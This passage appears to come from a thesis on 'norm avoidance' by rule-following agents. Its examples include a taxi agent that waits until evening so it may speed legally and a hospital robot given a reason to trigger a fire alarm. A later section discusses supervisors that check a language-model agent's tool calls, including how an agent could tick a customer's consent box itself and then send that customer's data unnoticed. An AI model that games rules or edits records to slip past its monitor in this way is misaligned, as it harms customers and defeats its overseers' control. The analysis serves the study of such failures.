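In one version, the taxi loses no points for time that passes before it has a passenger. Under the taxi company's rules, a taxi with a passenger in the evening counts as late, and late taxis are exempt from the ban on speeding. The taxi learned to wait until evening before picking anyone up so that it could speed. It earned the maximum of 140.5 points without violating any rules.

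This is the same fault as in the formula G(¬alarm → ward), which gives a hospital robot a reason to set off the fire alarm. Reasoning with rules doesn't prevent it, because the prover or the avatars correctly find that the exception applies. The thesis calls it "norm avoidance" and compares several ways to limit it in small test environments. It notes that a remedy shouldn't block acceptable conduct, which is difficult because the same behaviour can be innocent. For example, a lorry driver who waits until a night-time delivery ban ends at six is acting in line with the ban's purpose.

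The thesis also tests a more lenient method for choosing actions. If the strict method finds one action with no expected violations and another with 0.001, it rejects the second, even if the difference only reflects imperfect learning. The lenient method accepts any action within a fixed tolerance of the best. With a tolerance of one violation, the taxi cut across one pavement tile to save time, which it didn't do under the strict method. But the lenient method measures the tolerance from the best action available at each step, so it doesn't limit the whole journey to one violation, and on a map with ten such shortcuts the taxi might take them all.

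### Rules for an agent that uses tools

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as programs that send email or edit files. An engineer could put a supervisor between the model and its tools, to check every call against written rules and refuse the ones that break them. This would suit a model that somebody else has trained, since the engineer wouldn't have to retrain it. But most of the difficulties with compliance specifications would come back. Suppose a customer-service agent has these three rules:

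- Don't send customer data outside the firm unless the customer has consented.
- Don't delete a record before backing it up.
- Answer every complaint within a day.

The second rule depends on what the agent has done before, so a supervisor that checks only the current call can't enforce it. The supervisor has to track the history of each record, for example with an automaton for the violation specification ¬backup U delete. As with the data sets under the Privacy Act, a single label for all the records isn't enough, because once the agent had backed up one record, the supervisor would allow it to delete any of them.

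The supervisor can't enforce the third rule by refusing calls, because a model that ignores a complaint makes no call to refuse. The supervisor could remind the model as the deadline approaches, or pass the complaint to a person, but somebody would have to program either response separately.

The first rule is difficult to apply because it is not always clear what counts as "customer data", although the rule looks easiest because it concerns a single call and has one clear exception. A spreadsheet of names and addresses qualifies, but an email that describes one customer's unusual complaint may identify her without naming her.

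The exception causes another problem if the agent has a tool that can edit customer records, including the box that shows consent. The agent can then tick the box and send the data, and the supervisor will find no violation. The engineer can prevent this by forbidding the agent to edit that box, but only if she foresees the problem.
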